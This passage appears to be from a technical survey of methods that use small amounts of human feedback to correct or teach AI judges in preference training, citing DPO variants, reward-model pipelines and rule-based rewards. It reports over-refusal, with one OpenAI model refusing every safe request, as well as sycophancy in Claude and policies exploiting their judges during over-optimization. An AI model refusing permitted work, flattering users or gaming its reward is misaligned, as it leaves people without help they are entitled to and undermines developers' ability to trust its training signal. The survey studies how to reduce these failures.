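The bound helps show which quantities matter, but it isn't useful for planning a budget. The probability of a whole answer is tiny, so 1/q is extremely large. The second term also makes the correction look more efficient than it is. At a disagreement rate of 20%, the term is the same as it would be with ν = 1 and five times as many human labels, which might suggest that each label is worth five. In the win-rate example, the same disagreement rate added only 24% to the value of the human labels at λ = 1.

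### How well Debiased DPO worked

The main experiments covered continuing film reviews in a positive tone, summarizing Reddit posts, and answering single questions from HH-RLHF. Xia and colleagues started from labels that they treated as true, flipped 40% of them at random to imitate a biased AI judge, and restored the true label on 20% of the pairs to imitate human feedback. They compared their method with plain DPO on the mixed labels and with DPO on all the true labels. In a further test on dialogue, they replaced the random flips with labels from a real but weak judge.

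The temperature in the table sets how random the model's word choices are. Win rates can't be compared between tasks because the opponents differ. The last column shows what share of the gap between plain mixing and using all true labels the correction closed.

| Task | Plain mixing | Debiased DPO | All true labels | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% | 77% |
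| Summaries, temperature 0.1 | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 90% |
| Summaries, temperature 1.0 | 45.5% | 63.9% | 62.1% | 111% |
| Dialogue, temperature 0.1 | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% | 92% |
| Dialogue, temperature 0.7 | 59.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% | 102% |
| Dialogue with a weak judge, temperature 0.1 | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% | 60% |
| Dialogue with a weak judge, temperature 0.7 | 74.5% | 79.8% | 84.5% | 53% |

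The correction beat plain mixing every time, often by ten points or more. In two rows it also beat training on all the true labels. That is more likely due to chance, or to the extra force of the correction, than to the policy learning more from a fifth of the true labels than from all of them.

The first five rows use random flips, so they don't test the method on the systematic bias it is meant to correct. Random flips shrink the learned score gaps, which is why plain mixing did badly, but they don't make the worse answer score higher on any kind of pair, as systematic bias can.

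Developers can repair this kind of damage with a single number, the flip rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method called robust DPO, which uses the loss

Loss = [ (1 − ε) × (loss with the labels as recorded) − ε × (loss with the labels swapped) ] / (1 − 2ε)

where ε is the flip rate. At 40%, this is three times the recorded loss minus twice the swapped one. At 50% the denominator is zero, because the labels contain no information. A few hundred human labels would be enough to estimate ε, so robust DPO would have been a natural competitor in these experiments. The same guide puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%, well below the 40% that Xia and colleagues used.

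The rows with the weak judge, Qwen3-1.7B, are the better evidence because its errors presumably had patterns. In those rows, the correction closed only 53% to 60% of the gap. No people took part in this test. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B supplied the "human" labels and also scored the results, and the two models agreed on 62% of pairs. For the film reviews, GPT-4o mini stood in for people. Only the random-flip tests on summaries and dialogue used labels from real people, taken from existing datasets.

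Relabelling 20% of the pairs is also more than a small sample, and would cost $26,000 on a dataset of 100,000 pairs. With that many true labels, the most important missing comparison is DPO on the true labels alone. Debiased DPO has no λ, so it always gives the judge full weight. By the win-rate formula, a judge that is wrong on a random 40% of pairs adds so much noise at λ = 1 that the corrected estimate is only about as precise as one made from half as many human labels and no AI labels. Training differs from estimating a win rate, but discarding the AI labels might have worked as well or better. The random-flip tests also left the reweighting untested, because the human-labelled pairs were a random subset of the same dataset and every weight w should have been 1.

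### Debiased IPO and double robustness

Xia and colleagues' second method does not use the Bradley-Terry formula. When people choose one answer almost every time, the formula requires a very large score gap between the two answers, which can make DPO overfit. Identity preference optimization (IPO) instead maximizes the probability that people prefer the policy's answer to the reference model's, minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model.

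In Debiased IPO, the policy generates new answers throughout training, and the AI judge estimates how likely each is to beat two answers from the reference model. These new answers have no human labels, so the correction uses stored pairs that people have labelled. It weights each pair by how likely the current policy and the reference model are to generate its answers. The weights change with the policy, and the algorithm caps them so that a few pairs don't dominate the correction.

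This construction is doubly robust, meaning that the estimate converges to the right value if either the judge's probabilities or the model of who wrote the answers is correct. When both are somewhat wrong, the lasting bias depends on the product of the two errors. If the judge's probabilities are off by 0.1 and the weights by 20%, the bias is on the order of 0.02. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) gives a similar guarantee.

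Developers who generated the labelled answers themselves can compute the weights exactly, so they are protected even against a very bad judge. The guarantee matters most to those who use a public human dataset and have to guess how its answers were generated. It does not protect against errors in the human labels, because those labels define the target. If workers were told to reward refusals, even a perfect correction will teach the policy to refuse.

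The results for Debiased IPO were weaker. On film reviews, it won 87.4% of comparisons, against 79.9% for uncorrected IPO and 96.4% for IPO trained on all the true labels. But Sampled IPO, an uncorrected variant that trains on stored pairs, reached 86.8%. Sampled IPO also beat Debiased IPO in four of the six comparisons on summaries and dialogue. Adding a separate term for the human labels improved Debiased IPO in all seven comparisons. This suggests that Debiased IPO had been giving the judge too much weight, as the λ calculation would predict for labels this poor.

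Models supplied all the "human" labels in these runs. In one test on summaries, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b supplied them and Qwen3-30B-A3B was the faulty judge, although the same Qwen model had supplied the "human" labels in the test of Debiased DPO.

### A test with a human-only baseline

The missing baseline appears in *DeDPO* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which applied nearly the same correction to two image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. It kept the human labels on 25% of the pairs and used a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to label the rest. This model agreed with people on about 80% of pairs, and its errors were actual labeling mistakes rather than random flips. The scores below are PickScores, which a model trained on human choices assigns to images.

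| Dataset and model | 25% human labels only | Plain mixing | DeDPO | 100% human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiFA-5K, SD1.5 | 21.76 | 21.71 | 21.91 | 21.88 |
| FiFA-5K, SDXL | 22.57 | 22.61 | 22.83 | 22.84 |
| HPDv2, SD1.5 | 21.61 | 21.69 | 21.66 | 21.61 |
| HPDv2, SDXL | 22.48 | 22.52 | 22.55 | 22.53 |

DeDPO beat the human-only baseline in all four rows and plain mixing in three, and it roughly matched training on four times as many human labels. The differences are small, and on HPDv2 training on all the human labels was barely better than training on a quarter of them. These results are still better evidence for the correction than the random-flip experiments, because they involve real human labels, a real judge's errors and a human-only baseline, although they lack an AI-only baseline.

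Pham and colleagues also tested DeDPO with labels from CLIP, an older image-text model that agreed with people only about half the time. Labels this poor should add nothing to the human ones, and in three of the four settings they did not. But on FiFA-5K with SD1.5, DeDPO scored 21.90 with CLIP's labels, almost the same as with Qwen's and clearly above the 21.76 from human labels alone. Part of the gain there must come from something other than the information in the AI labels, perhaps the extra images or the stronger push on corrected pairs.

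The correction was most useful when AI labels were plentiful. With about 1,200 human labels, plain mixing peaked at 21.82 with 8,000 AI-labelled pairs and fell to 21.69 with 98,000, as the judge's errors outweighed the human labels. DeDPO stayed between 21.89 and 21.96 throughout.

### Reweighting doubtful labels without people

Another group of methods tries to repair the labels with no human sample at all. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each pair a reliability weight w between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the density ratio) and model the recorded label as

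P(label as recorded) = w × P(the true preference matches it) + (1 − w) × P(the true preference is the opposite)

A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, 0.5 makes the pair uninformative, and 0 reverses the label. The algorithm, RW-DPO, first trains a policy with DPO and then looks for labels that conflict with the policy's preferences. Pairs whose labels match those preferences, or conflict with them only mildly, keep a weight of exactly 1. Stronger conflicts lower the weight, and training continues with the new weights.

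Luo and colleagues tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 19,852 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, whose labels come from AI ratings. They first flipped 10% to 30% of the labels at random. A reward model then compared the results with those of DPO trained on the unflipped labels, so a 50% win rate means the two were equally good.

| Method | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
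|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Robust DPO, given the true flip rate | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO, an earlier method that mixes each label with its reverse | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

RW-DPO trained on data with flipped labels did better than DPO trained on clean data, even though it lowered the weight of only 30% to 31% of the flipped pairs, along with 11% to 13% of the others. It also scored 52.8% when no labels were flipped, so part of its advantage comes from pushing the model less hard to fit every label.

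No such method can also reliably tell, from one label on a close pair, whether the labeller made a mistake or held the minority view. Suppose a label has a 50% chance of having been flipped, and an observer knows exactly how strong the true preference is. When the two answers' scores differ by 1, the observer will still misjudge whether the label was flipped 27% of the time, because people choose the lower-scored answer that often. When the scores differ by 3, the error rate falls to about 5%.

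Systematic bias is even harder to correct, because RW-DPO judges each label using a policy trained on all of them. The theory requires this first policy to point in roughly the right direction, and Luo and colleagues note that this condition can fail when flipped labels depend on a feature of the answers. In simulations with such flips, RW-DPO reduced the error in the learned direction only from 0.591 to 0.566, while a model trained on correct labels had an error of 0.153. In the padding example, RW-DPO has the same weakness as RLTHF, because the 1,000 correct labels look like the wrong ones.

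## Teaching the AI judge from human feedback

Developers can use human feedback to improve the AI judge itself, instead of correcting the training loss to offset its mistakes. The improved judge then labels everything else. If the judge favours padded answers, relabelling a pair by hand fixes only that label, but a judge that has learned to recognise padding can label all 5,000 pairs in the earlier example correctly. If the judge learns something wrong from the feedback, that error affects its labels just as widely.

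Developers can write a rubric for the judge, put a few fixed examples in its prompt, retrieve similar human-labelled cases for each new comparison, or fine-tune the judge on human reasoning. Only fine-tuning changes the judge's weights.

### Rubrics

Rubrics can bring an AI judge's scores closer to those of experts. In *iRULER* (2026), a study of AI feedback on writing, two English tutors and an AI judge scored the same work. The tutors' agreement with the judge's total scores was 0.88 when the judge used a rubric and 0.76 with a text-only version (1 is perfect agreement). Agreement on individual criteria was lower, between 0.53 and 0.73.

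Language models often write flawed rubrics. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) lists the usual faults: missing criteria, criteria that mix several qualities, criteria that reward the wrong thing, and criteria that overlap. Overlap can bring back the judge's bias towards long answers, for example when three out of ten criteria reward thoroughness under different names.

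According to *JudgmentBench* (2026), it is an open question whether rubrics generated from a model answer are about as good as expert-written ones in professional fields where experts disagree about the model answer itself. Many developers assume they are. Researchers have rarely been able to compare rubrics with preference labels directly, because they lacked data in which the same experts provided both for the same tasks.

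A good rubric also needs a capable judge. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) developed rubrics from examples of expert human writing, then had several judges apply them to texts by experts and by the model Muse Spark 1.1. The weakest judge, Qwen3.5-27B, scored the model's stories and Wikipedia articles above the human ones, while the stronger judges scored the human texts higher.

### Retrieving human-labelled cases

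*Skywork-Reward-V2*, from the Chinese company Skywork AI, used human-labelled cases to guide AI annotators. The researchers collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Language models had written the prompts or answers in over 99% of the pairs. After cleaning the data in two stages, the researchers kept 26 million pairs and trained reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

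Before people checked a preference pair, language models recorded the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a good answer would need, and a guideline for choosing. Human annotators then verified the preference label and corrected what the models had recorded. They could use AI assistants and search engines, and had to search to check factual claims, but they made the final decision themselves.

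Fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the researchers, did this work. Each pair took them ten seconds to five minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. The paper reports that fewer than 500,000 pairs went through full human verification. At the stated pace of 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months, the total would be closer to 100,000, or 0.4% of the final data.

The first stage covered fewer than a million pairs in eight rounds. Each round had three steps:

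1. The researchers trained a reward model on the AI-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-labelled ones.
2. They searched the unchecked data for pairs similar to those the reward model found difficult. If it gave the correct answer a probability p of 50% or less, they retrieved eight similar pairs. Above 50%, they retrieved 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, which is four pairs at 60% and one at 90%.
3. AI annotators labelled the retrieved pairs. For each one, the prompt included up to eight similar comparisons that people had already labelled. Several language models judged each pair repeatedly, and the researchers combined their votes.

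This search compares the reward model with human labels instead of the AI judge's labels, so it can find mistakes that RLTHF would miss. If people have labelled a few padded answers as worse, a reward model that scores padded answers higher will get these pairs wrong, however confident it is. The search then finds more padded answers, and the AI annotators are given the human labels on padding when they label the new answers. But if none of the human-labelled pairs involve padding, the search cannot find the problem.

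In the second stage, the pipeline processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human help. AI annotators, again with human-labelled examples in their prompts, judged only the pairs whose existing labels conflicted with the predictions of the best reward model from the first stage. The researchers also trained a separate reward model only on human-verified pairs and used it as a second check on the existing labels. People who examined samples of the results agreed with 86% of the labels that the two reward models had kept and 92% of those the models had reversed.

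The 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters. About 290,000 checked preference pairs were enough to beat the earlier model, while adding 12 million unchecked pairs brought almost no improvement. On a private test set, the new model agreed with people 81% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 74% of the time.

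### How much came from people

The researchers compared human and AI checking only in the first round, because repeating all eight rounds would have taken too long. Filtering new data with AI annotators alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human checking raised it by 2.3 points. Adding retrieved human examples to the AI annotators' prompts contributed 0.9 points.

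A second experiment suggests that the benefit of human checking depended on the help annotators received. The same annotators checked three similar sets of answer pairs, each with a different level of help, to improve a reward model that initially scored 71.0. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, their checking raised the score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points with the AI-written descriptions and 3.2 with the full procedure, which included search engines and AI assistants. Reward models trained on the three sets before this checking already differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain from unaided human judgement is too small to distinguish from differences in the data.

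The researchers also relabelled the human-verified pairs in several ways and measured agreement with the verified labels.

| Who labelled the pairs | Objective choices | Subjective choices |
|---|---|---|
| AI annotators alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI annotators with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| AI annotators with human guidance and retrieved cases | 93% | 84% |

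The combination beat either source alone, but this test favours it. People had produced the reference labels with AI help, so agreement with those labels partly measures how closely each method resembles the way they were made. The retrieved cases also came from the same human-labelled collection, and some may have been very similar to the pair being tested. The reward-model scores are stronger evidence, and they also show a benefit from combining people with AI tools.

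### Learning from written reasons

Developers can train a judge to write a critique before its verdict and reward it when the verdict matches a human preference label. But the label does not include the reason for the preference. With only two possible verdicts, the judge will often choose the right one for the wrong reason, which training then reinforces.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a person and an AI judge compare two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The person preferred the first answer because the second contained historical errors. The judge also chose the first, but wrote that both answers were factually correct and that the first was better organised. Training only on the person's choice would reward the judge even though it missed the errors.

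The researchers compared judges' critiques with comments that people had written for HelpSteer3, a public dataset from NVIDIA. Among correct verdicts, 26% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet came with a critique that missed the human's main argument. (Gemini 2.5 Pro made this comparison, so it was also grading itself.)

Human comments also make it easier for a model to check a critique. On a sample of 49 critiques, Gemini 2.5 Pro on its own was 73% accurate at judging whether a critique was sound. When it instead scored each critique by its overlap with the main points of the human comment, its accuracy was 92%. The accuracy of GPT-4o mini, a much weaker model, rose from 27% to 73%.

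Wang and colleagues therefore gave the judge one point for a correct verdict, plus a bonus if its critique matched the human comment well enough. A wrong verdict earned nothing, regardless of the critique. Most preference datasets have no human comments, so the researchers trained a helper model to predict the bonus for pairs without them. They kept updating the helper as the judge's critiques changed, because a fixed helper became less accurate during training. Giving the bonus only on pairs with human comments worked worse than using no comments at all, probably because the judge then received different rewards for the same behaviour.

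With this method, a 7-billion-parameter judge improved on all seven benchmarks. The published scores average 61.6% for training on labels alone and 63.4% for training with comments, a gain of about 1.9 points. The paper reports the second average as 64.8%, which would make the gain 3.2 points, but that average does not match the individual scores it publishes.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, argue that a single bonus wastes most of what a comment contains. Their method turns the comment into a list of points that a good critique should cover, and trains a second model to write such lists for pairs without comments. A verifier then marks each point as covered, missing or misstated, and scores the critique as

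score = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

where m is the number of points covered, u the number missing and e the number misstated. A critique that covers three points, misses one and misstates one scores 6/9, or 0.67. If all the judge's attempts at a comparison reach the wrong verdict, one attempt is repeated with the list of missed and misstated points in view, but without the correct verdict. A successful second attempt gives the judge something to learn from.

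Of the 60,000 training pairs, 12,000 had human comments from HelpSteer3. The next table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks for two judges.

| Training method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Preference labels | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Labels and a bonus for matching comments | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| Labels and lists of points (EnGRICH) | 69.2% | 70.3% |

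In these runs, the bonus from Wang and colleagues made almost no difference, but the lists added about three points. The lists helped only when the model that wrote them kept learning during training. When the researchers froze that model after its initial training on the human comments, the Gemma judge averaged 66.7%, slightly lower than with training on labels alone.

People wrote the HelpSteer3 comments, but a strong model, Qwen3.7-Max, turned them into lists and marked the first critiques, so some of the gain may come from that model's judgement. However, results improved as the number of human comments rose from zero to 12,000, which suggests that the comments contributed too.

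Teaching from a small set of written comments is an older idea. *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language* (Jin, Mehri and colleagues, 2023) had people criticize and rewrite 1,000 answers, then trained a model to do both. Human raters preferred its revisions to those of a model trained to revise without writing a critique, but only 54% of the time. *RLBFF* (2025) instead converted HelpSteer3 comments into principles that an answer either meets or fails.

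### Updating the judge during training

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested whether fresh expert comments can protect a judge against over-optimization. In their method, developers train the policy until real quality starts to fall, collect comments on its latest answers, use them to update the judge, and continue training.

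The experiments used two tasks that have no answer key. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Haiku 4.5 planned the first experiment for a proposed AI safety project. In each case, a copy of the model being trained served as the judge. Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for the human expert on the stories, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so on the research plans. The stand-in expert critiqued each answer in detail and scored it out of 100.

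Ye and Benton measured success by the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (score reached − starting score) / (best score − starting score)

The expert supplies all three scores. Training the policy directly on the expert's scores gives the best score. This took roughly 150,000 graded stories and raised their average score by 39 points, so a method that raises it by 19.5 points recovers 50% of the gap. For the research plans, the full gap was 18 points.

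| Method | Qwen3-8B, stories | Haiku 4.5, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Untaught judge | 8% | 39% |
| Judge with an improved prompt | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned judge, less data | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned judge, more data | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

Even the untaught judge's results depended partly on the expert, which checked the policy every 50 to 100 steps so that the researchers could stop training before quality fell.

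### What prompting could and could not fix

The prompting method that worked best on stories had the expert model compare ten of its own critiques with the judge's and write a rubric to correct the differences. The researchers generated 20 rubrics this way, kept the three that agreed best with the expert, and averaged their scores. After every 50 training steps, the expert graded 100 new stories. If quality had clearly fallen, the researchers wrote new rubrics using recent stories.

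To compare rubrics, Ye and Benton measured whether the judge and the expert preferred the same answers to the same prompt. If the expert scores three stories 40, 50 and 60 and the judge scores them 70, 80 and 90, the agreement is perfect, because this type of reinforcement learning uses only each score's distance from the group average. In a simplified model of training, one small step changes the expert's average score by an amount proportional to

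average of (expert's score × judge's distance from its group average)

The formula predicts improvement whenever the judge and the expert are positively correlated within prompts, but in the experiments, quality sometimes fell while the correlation was still positive. The formula was more useful for choosing between similar rubrics than for predicting when to stop.

The first set of rubrics gave most of the benefit. Later sets hardly improved the stories, and the judge soon gave nearly all the stories high scores. Haiku's rubrics did no better than its untaught judge, which was already much stronger than Qwen's. Putting five of the expert's full critiques into the prompt worked worse than a rubric because the policy learned to exploit the judge sooner. Using separate examples for every story topic took around 5,000 expert samples and recovered about 35% of the gap for Qwen, but it did not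 help Haiku.

The sample counts include far more than the critiques used to write the rubrics. Writing a rubric took only ten critiques, but choosing among the candidates took 800 graded stories, and each check took another 100. A full run used about 3,000 samples. Real experts would have to give just as much feedback, since a developer cannot tell from ten critiques whether a new rubric has improved the judge.

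### Scores, comments and fresh feedback

Fine-tuning was more effective because it let the judge learn from thousands of critiques. Ye and Benton trained it to reproduce the expert's full critique and score. These judges were robust enough that the researchers updated them on a fixed schedule rather than waiting for quality to fall. The smallest run for Qwen started with 3,000 graded stories and added 1,500 at each update, every 500 training steps. The largest run started with 20,000 and added 10,000 every 800 steps.

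Fine-tuning needed a large first batch because, with too few samples, it lowered Qwen's agreement with the expert below what it had been without any teaching.

The expert's written comments mattered more than its scores. In one version, the judge was given only the comments, used them to write its own critique and score, and was then trained to produce similar critiques without the comments. This closed about 80% of the gap, as much as training on comments and scores together. A judge trained only to predict scores failed within 200 steps after every update, even though it learned from as many graded stories as the largest run.

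A comment can identify a fault, such as an incoherent plot, that a score alone does not reveal. But the score-only judge also produced its number without writing any reasoning, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the comments from the effect of reasoning before scoring. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues and in EnGRICH, all the judges wrote critiques, and human comments still improved on labels alone by two to three points.

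Another test shows the value of recent feedback. The researchers retrained Qwen from the beginning with judges saved at different stages of the original run. The judge trained only on feedback about early stories did not recover the full gap, while those from later updates did. The judges were about equally good at first, but the later ones remained accurate for longer. The later judges were also trained on feedback about more stories, so quantity may explain part of the improvement.

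These results are encouraging for small amounts of human feedback, but no people gave feedback in the experiments. The same Claude model taught the judge and graded the final answers, so recovering 100% of the gap means scoring as well with that model as direct training did. Ye and Benton tested two tasks and ran each method with only one or two random seeds. A twentyfold reduction from 150,000 samples also still leaves 7,500, and writing that many critiques at ten minutes each would take a person 1,250 hours.

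### Why choosing samples made no difference

Ye and Benton also tried to choose more informative samples for the prompt. One method picked the answers on which the judge's repeated scores varied most, and the other picked those on which the judge disagreed most with the expert. Neither made the judge agree with the expert more than choosing samples at random did.

This is compatible with the gains from targeted labels in RLTHF, because the two methods use human feedback differently. In RLTHF, a human label removes an error from the training data only if the AI label was wrong. A rubric summarizes general lessons from about ten critiques, and almost any ten weak stories may show the same common faults. RLTHF also chose pairs from a large dataset over several rounds, whereas Ye and Benton chose samples from a pool of about 100.

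The test would also have missed a small benefit, because two rubrics written from the same samples differed more in quality than the selection methods did on average. Ye and Benton measured only how well the judge agreed with the expert and did not train a separate policy for each method. They also did not test selection for fine-tuning, where the judge learns from thousands of samples and rare failures might matter more. Choosing by disagreement would not have saved expert time anyway, because the expert had to grade the whole pool first.

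### Judges taught by live experts

Some work from 2026 involves people directly, usually in smaller roles. For *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), subject experts graded 100 rewritten search queries. They gave each query an overall grade from 0 to 2 for whether the passages it retrieved answered the question, and four more grades to explain why. The researchers used this feedback to check an AI judge before using its scores as the training reward, and to provide examples for its prompt. A sample of 100 queries can miss rare faults.

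*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) used human raters' reasons to improve the judge's rubric over several rounds. The raters labelled explanations that accompany product or content recommendations, and wrote down why an explanation failed. A language model then revised the rubric to fix the judge's errors. When the judge and the rater both marked an explanation as failing, another model checked whether they did so for the same reason. This check catches the problem that Wang and colleagues found, in which the judge's verdict is correct but its critique is mistaken.

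Experts can also review the judge's rubric without labelling many examples. In *Open Rubric System* (2026), the developers use a small set of preference data from one field to find where the judge goes wrong, then propose changes to its rubric. Experts periodically review the proposals, settle ambiguous cases and approve changes before the judge uses them. This takes little of the experts' time, but they mainly see failures that the preference data has already exposed.

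## Small datasets written against a named failure

Developers who already know what a model gets wrong don't have to search a large dataset for the failure or improve the AI judge in general. They can write a few hundred or a few thousand examples of that one failure and train on them. The work usually follows a cycle:

1. Find the failure, through complaints, usage data or tests.
2. Write down the behaviour wanted instead, in enough detail that different labellers would apply it the same way.
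3. Collect a small dataset that isolates the failure.
4. Train the policy on it, or change the reward that the policy learns from.
5. Test the new model on fresh cases of the failure and on everything else it does.

Anthropic's recent work on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, roughly followed this cycle. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automatic classifier on conversations in which people sought advice. The sycophancy rate was 9% overall, 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality, according to results quoted on Willison's blog (2026).

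According to Analytics Vidhya's *How People are Figuring Out Life With Claude*, Anthropic looked for what triggered the sycophantic answers and found that users had often criticized Claude's first assessment or supplied a lot of one-sided detail. It then designed artificial relationship scenarios, sampled two answers to each from Claude, and had another Claude model grade them against a written description of ideal behaviour. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, and Anthropic also saw improvements in other domains. The new data may not account for all of this, since model versions usually differ in several ways. The grades were AI feedback, while humans contributed the description of ideal behaviour.

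### Pairs that differ in one thing

Suppose a model praises bad plans. A user asks what it thinks of her plan to spend her $40,000 savings on opening a café on a street that already has three. In both pairs below, the preferred answer is the honest one, but only one pair has answers that differ in honesty alone.

| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches candour | I can see how much work you've put into this, but I'd advise against it. Three cafés already compete on that street, and one slow year could use up your savings. | I can see how much work you've put into this, and I'd say go for it. Three cafés on that street prove the demand, and your savings will cover one slow year. |
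| Teaches rudeness by accident | Bad idea. Three cafés compete there already. You'll lose your savings. | I can see how much work you've put into this, and I'd say go for it. Three cafés on that street prove the demand, and your savings will cover one slow year. |

The two answers in the candour pair have the same opening, tone and length, but in the rudeness pair the preferred answer is also colder and shorter.

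A very simple reward model shows the effect. Ignore length, and let the score be

score = c × candour + k × warmth

where each feature is 1 if the answer has it and 0 if not. In the rudeness pair, the score gap is c − k. Training that starts with both weights at zero raises c and lowers k by equal amounts, so when the gap reaches 2, c is 1 and k is −1. If this model then compares two equally honest answers, one warm and one cold, it predicts that people will choose the cold one 73% of the time. With the candour pair, the gap is c alone, and k stays at zero.

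Even a thousand perfect candour pairs can teach the wrong behaviour if every plan in them is bad. The preferred answer is then always the critical one, and a policy can learn to criticize whatever it sees. Anthropic's classifier checked for praise "proportional to the merit of ideas", so the dataset also needs good plans. The developers can change one fact, so that the street has no café and a large office opposite, and then prefer an answer that encourages the user over one that invents objections. With both versions in the data, a policy that always praises or always criticizes will not match all the preferred answers.

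*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI dataset with too few examples of refusals as bad answers. Paid annotators had rated answers to safety-related prompts, some of which were safe but sounded dangerous. The first model trained on this data refused every safe request in the test set. Only a third of the data for safe prompts included a refusal as an example of a bad answer, and across the dataset good refusals outnumbered bad ones three to one. These ratings made up only 1% of the reward model's data. The researchers fixed the problem by replacing one of the weaker answers to each safe prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50.

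Matched examples have since become common. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents designed 1,601 training methods to reduce ten failures, and 55% of the methods used matched examples. One method aimed to stop a small model from going along with falsehoods. Each example gave the model a text to continue that contained either a true or a false statement. The target answer corrected the statement if it was false (the capital of Australia is Sydney) and continued the text if it was true. The two versions were otherwise identical, so the model could not succeed by contradicting everything.

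### Labellers and their agreement

Labellers need to know the subject, because each mistake has more influence in a small dataset. In one of OpenAI's experiments, some annotators ranked answers about self-harm higher if they gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which doesn't help people in other countries. Mu and colleagues attribute this to underspecified instructions, which leave annotators to rely on their own assumptions.

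Experts don't always agree either. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI answers about mental health. Their intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 depending on the criterion. If the differences were random, then by the standard formula, reaching a reliability of 0.8 would require averaging the ratings of about 10 psychiatrists on the criterion with the most agreement and 42 on the one with the least. But the paper attributes the disagreement to different views of what a good answer is. If so, an average might be a compromise that none of the psychiatrists would endorse, and a developer would do better to decide which view the model should follow.

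Written criteria can make raters more consistent. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) developed criteria with psychologists and psychiatrists for judging answers to users who show symptoms of psychosis. Raters who were not clinicians reached substantial agreement with one another. This shows that they understood the criteria in the same way, though clinicians might still have judged some answers differently.

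Developers should therefore have several experts label the same examples before training on any of them. If the experts often disagree, the instructions may be unclear, in which case rewriting them will help, or the experts may want different things.

### Rule-based rewards at OpenAI

Mu and colleagues wanted a model that refuses dangerous requests briefly and politely without refusing harmless ones. They already had a reward model trained on human labels for helpfulness. They wrote rules and had an AI judge check responses against them during reinforcement learning, instead of adding thousands of human safety labels. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* reports that the company had used the technique since the launch of GPT-4.

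The judge answers narrow yes/no questions about each answer, such as whether it contains an apology, refuses, or criticizes the user. The researchers found that language models do this more accurately than they apply a long policy all at once. The probability of each "yes" becomes a feature φ, and the total reward is

total reward = (score from the general reward model) + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

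The weights w depend on the kind of request. A refusal should raise the reward when the request is dangerous and lower it when the request is safe. To set the weights, the researchers had a model write four answers of known quality to each prompt, for example one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one that complied. They then minimized

loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of worse answer − total reward of better answer)

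Suppose a user asks how to kill a Python process (a running program). The general reward model scores a helpful answer 1.2 and a refusal 1.1, a gap of 0.1, so the loss is 0.9. Now suppose the weight on "refuses" is −2 for safe requests, and the judge assigns that label a probability of 95% for the refusal and 2% for the helpful answer. The refusal's total falls to −0.8 and the helpful answer's to 1.16. The gap is now larger than 1, so the loss is zero. Each kind of request has about 20 weights, so a laptop can fit them in a few minutes.

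The human feedback specific to safety was a set of 518 answers, which the researchers labelled themselves by marking statements about them as true or false. They used these labels to find the judge's mistakes and rewrite its prompts by hand. The largest judge was 94% accurate on the set and the smallest was 44% accurate, so the method still needed a capable judge.

For the human-feedback baseline, experienced annotators rated four answers to each of about 5,900 training prompts, or roughly 23,500 answers. The researchers compared models trained each way without knowing which model wrote each answer.

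| Training | Answers without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

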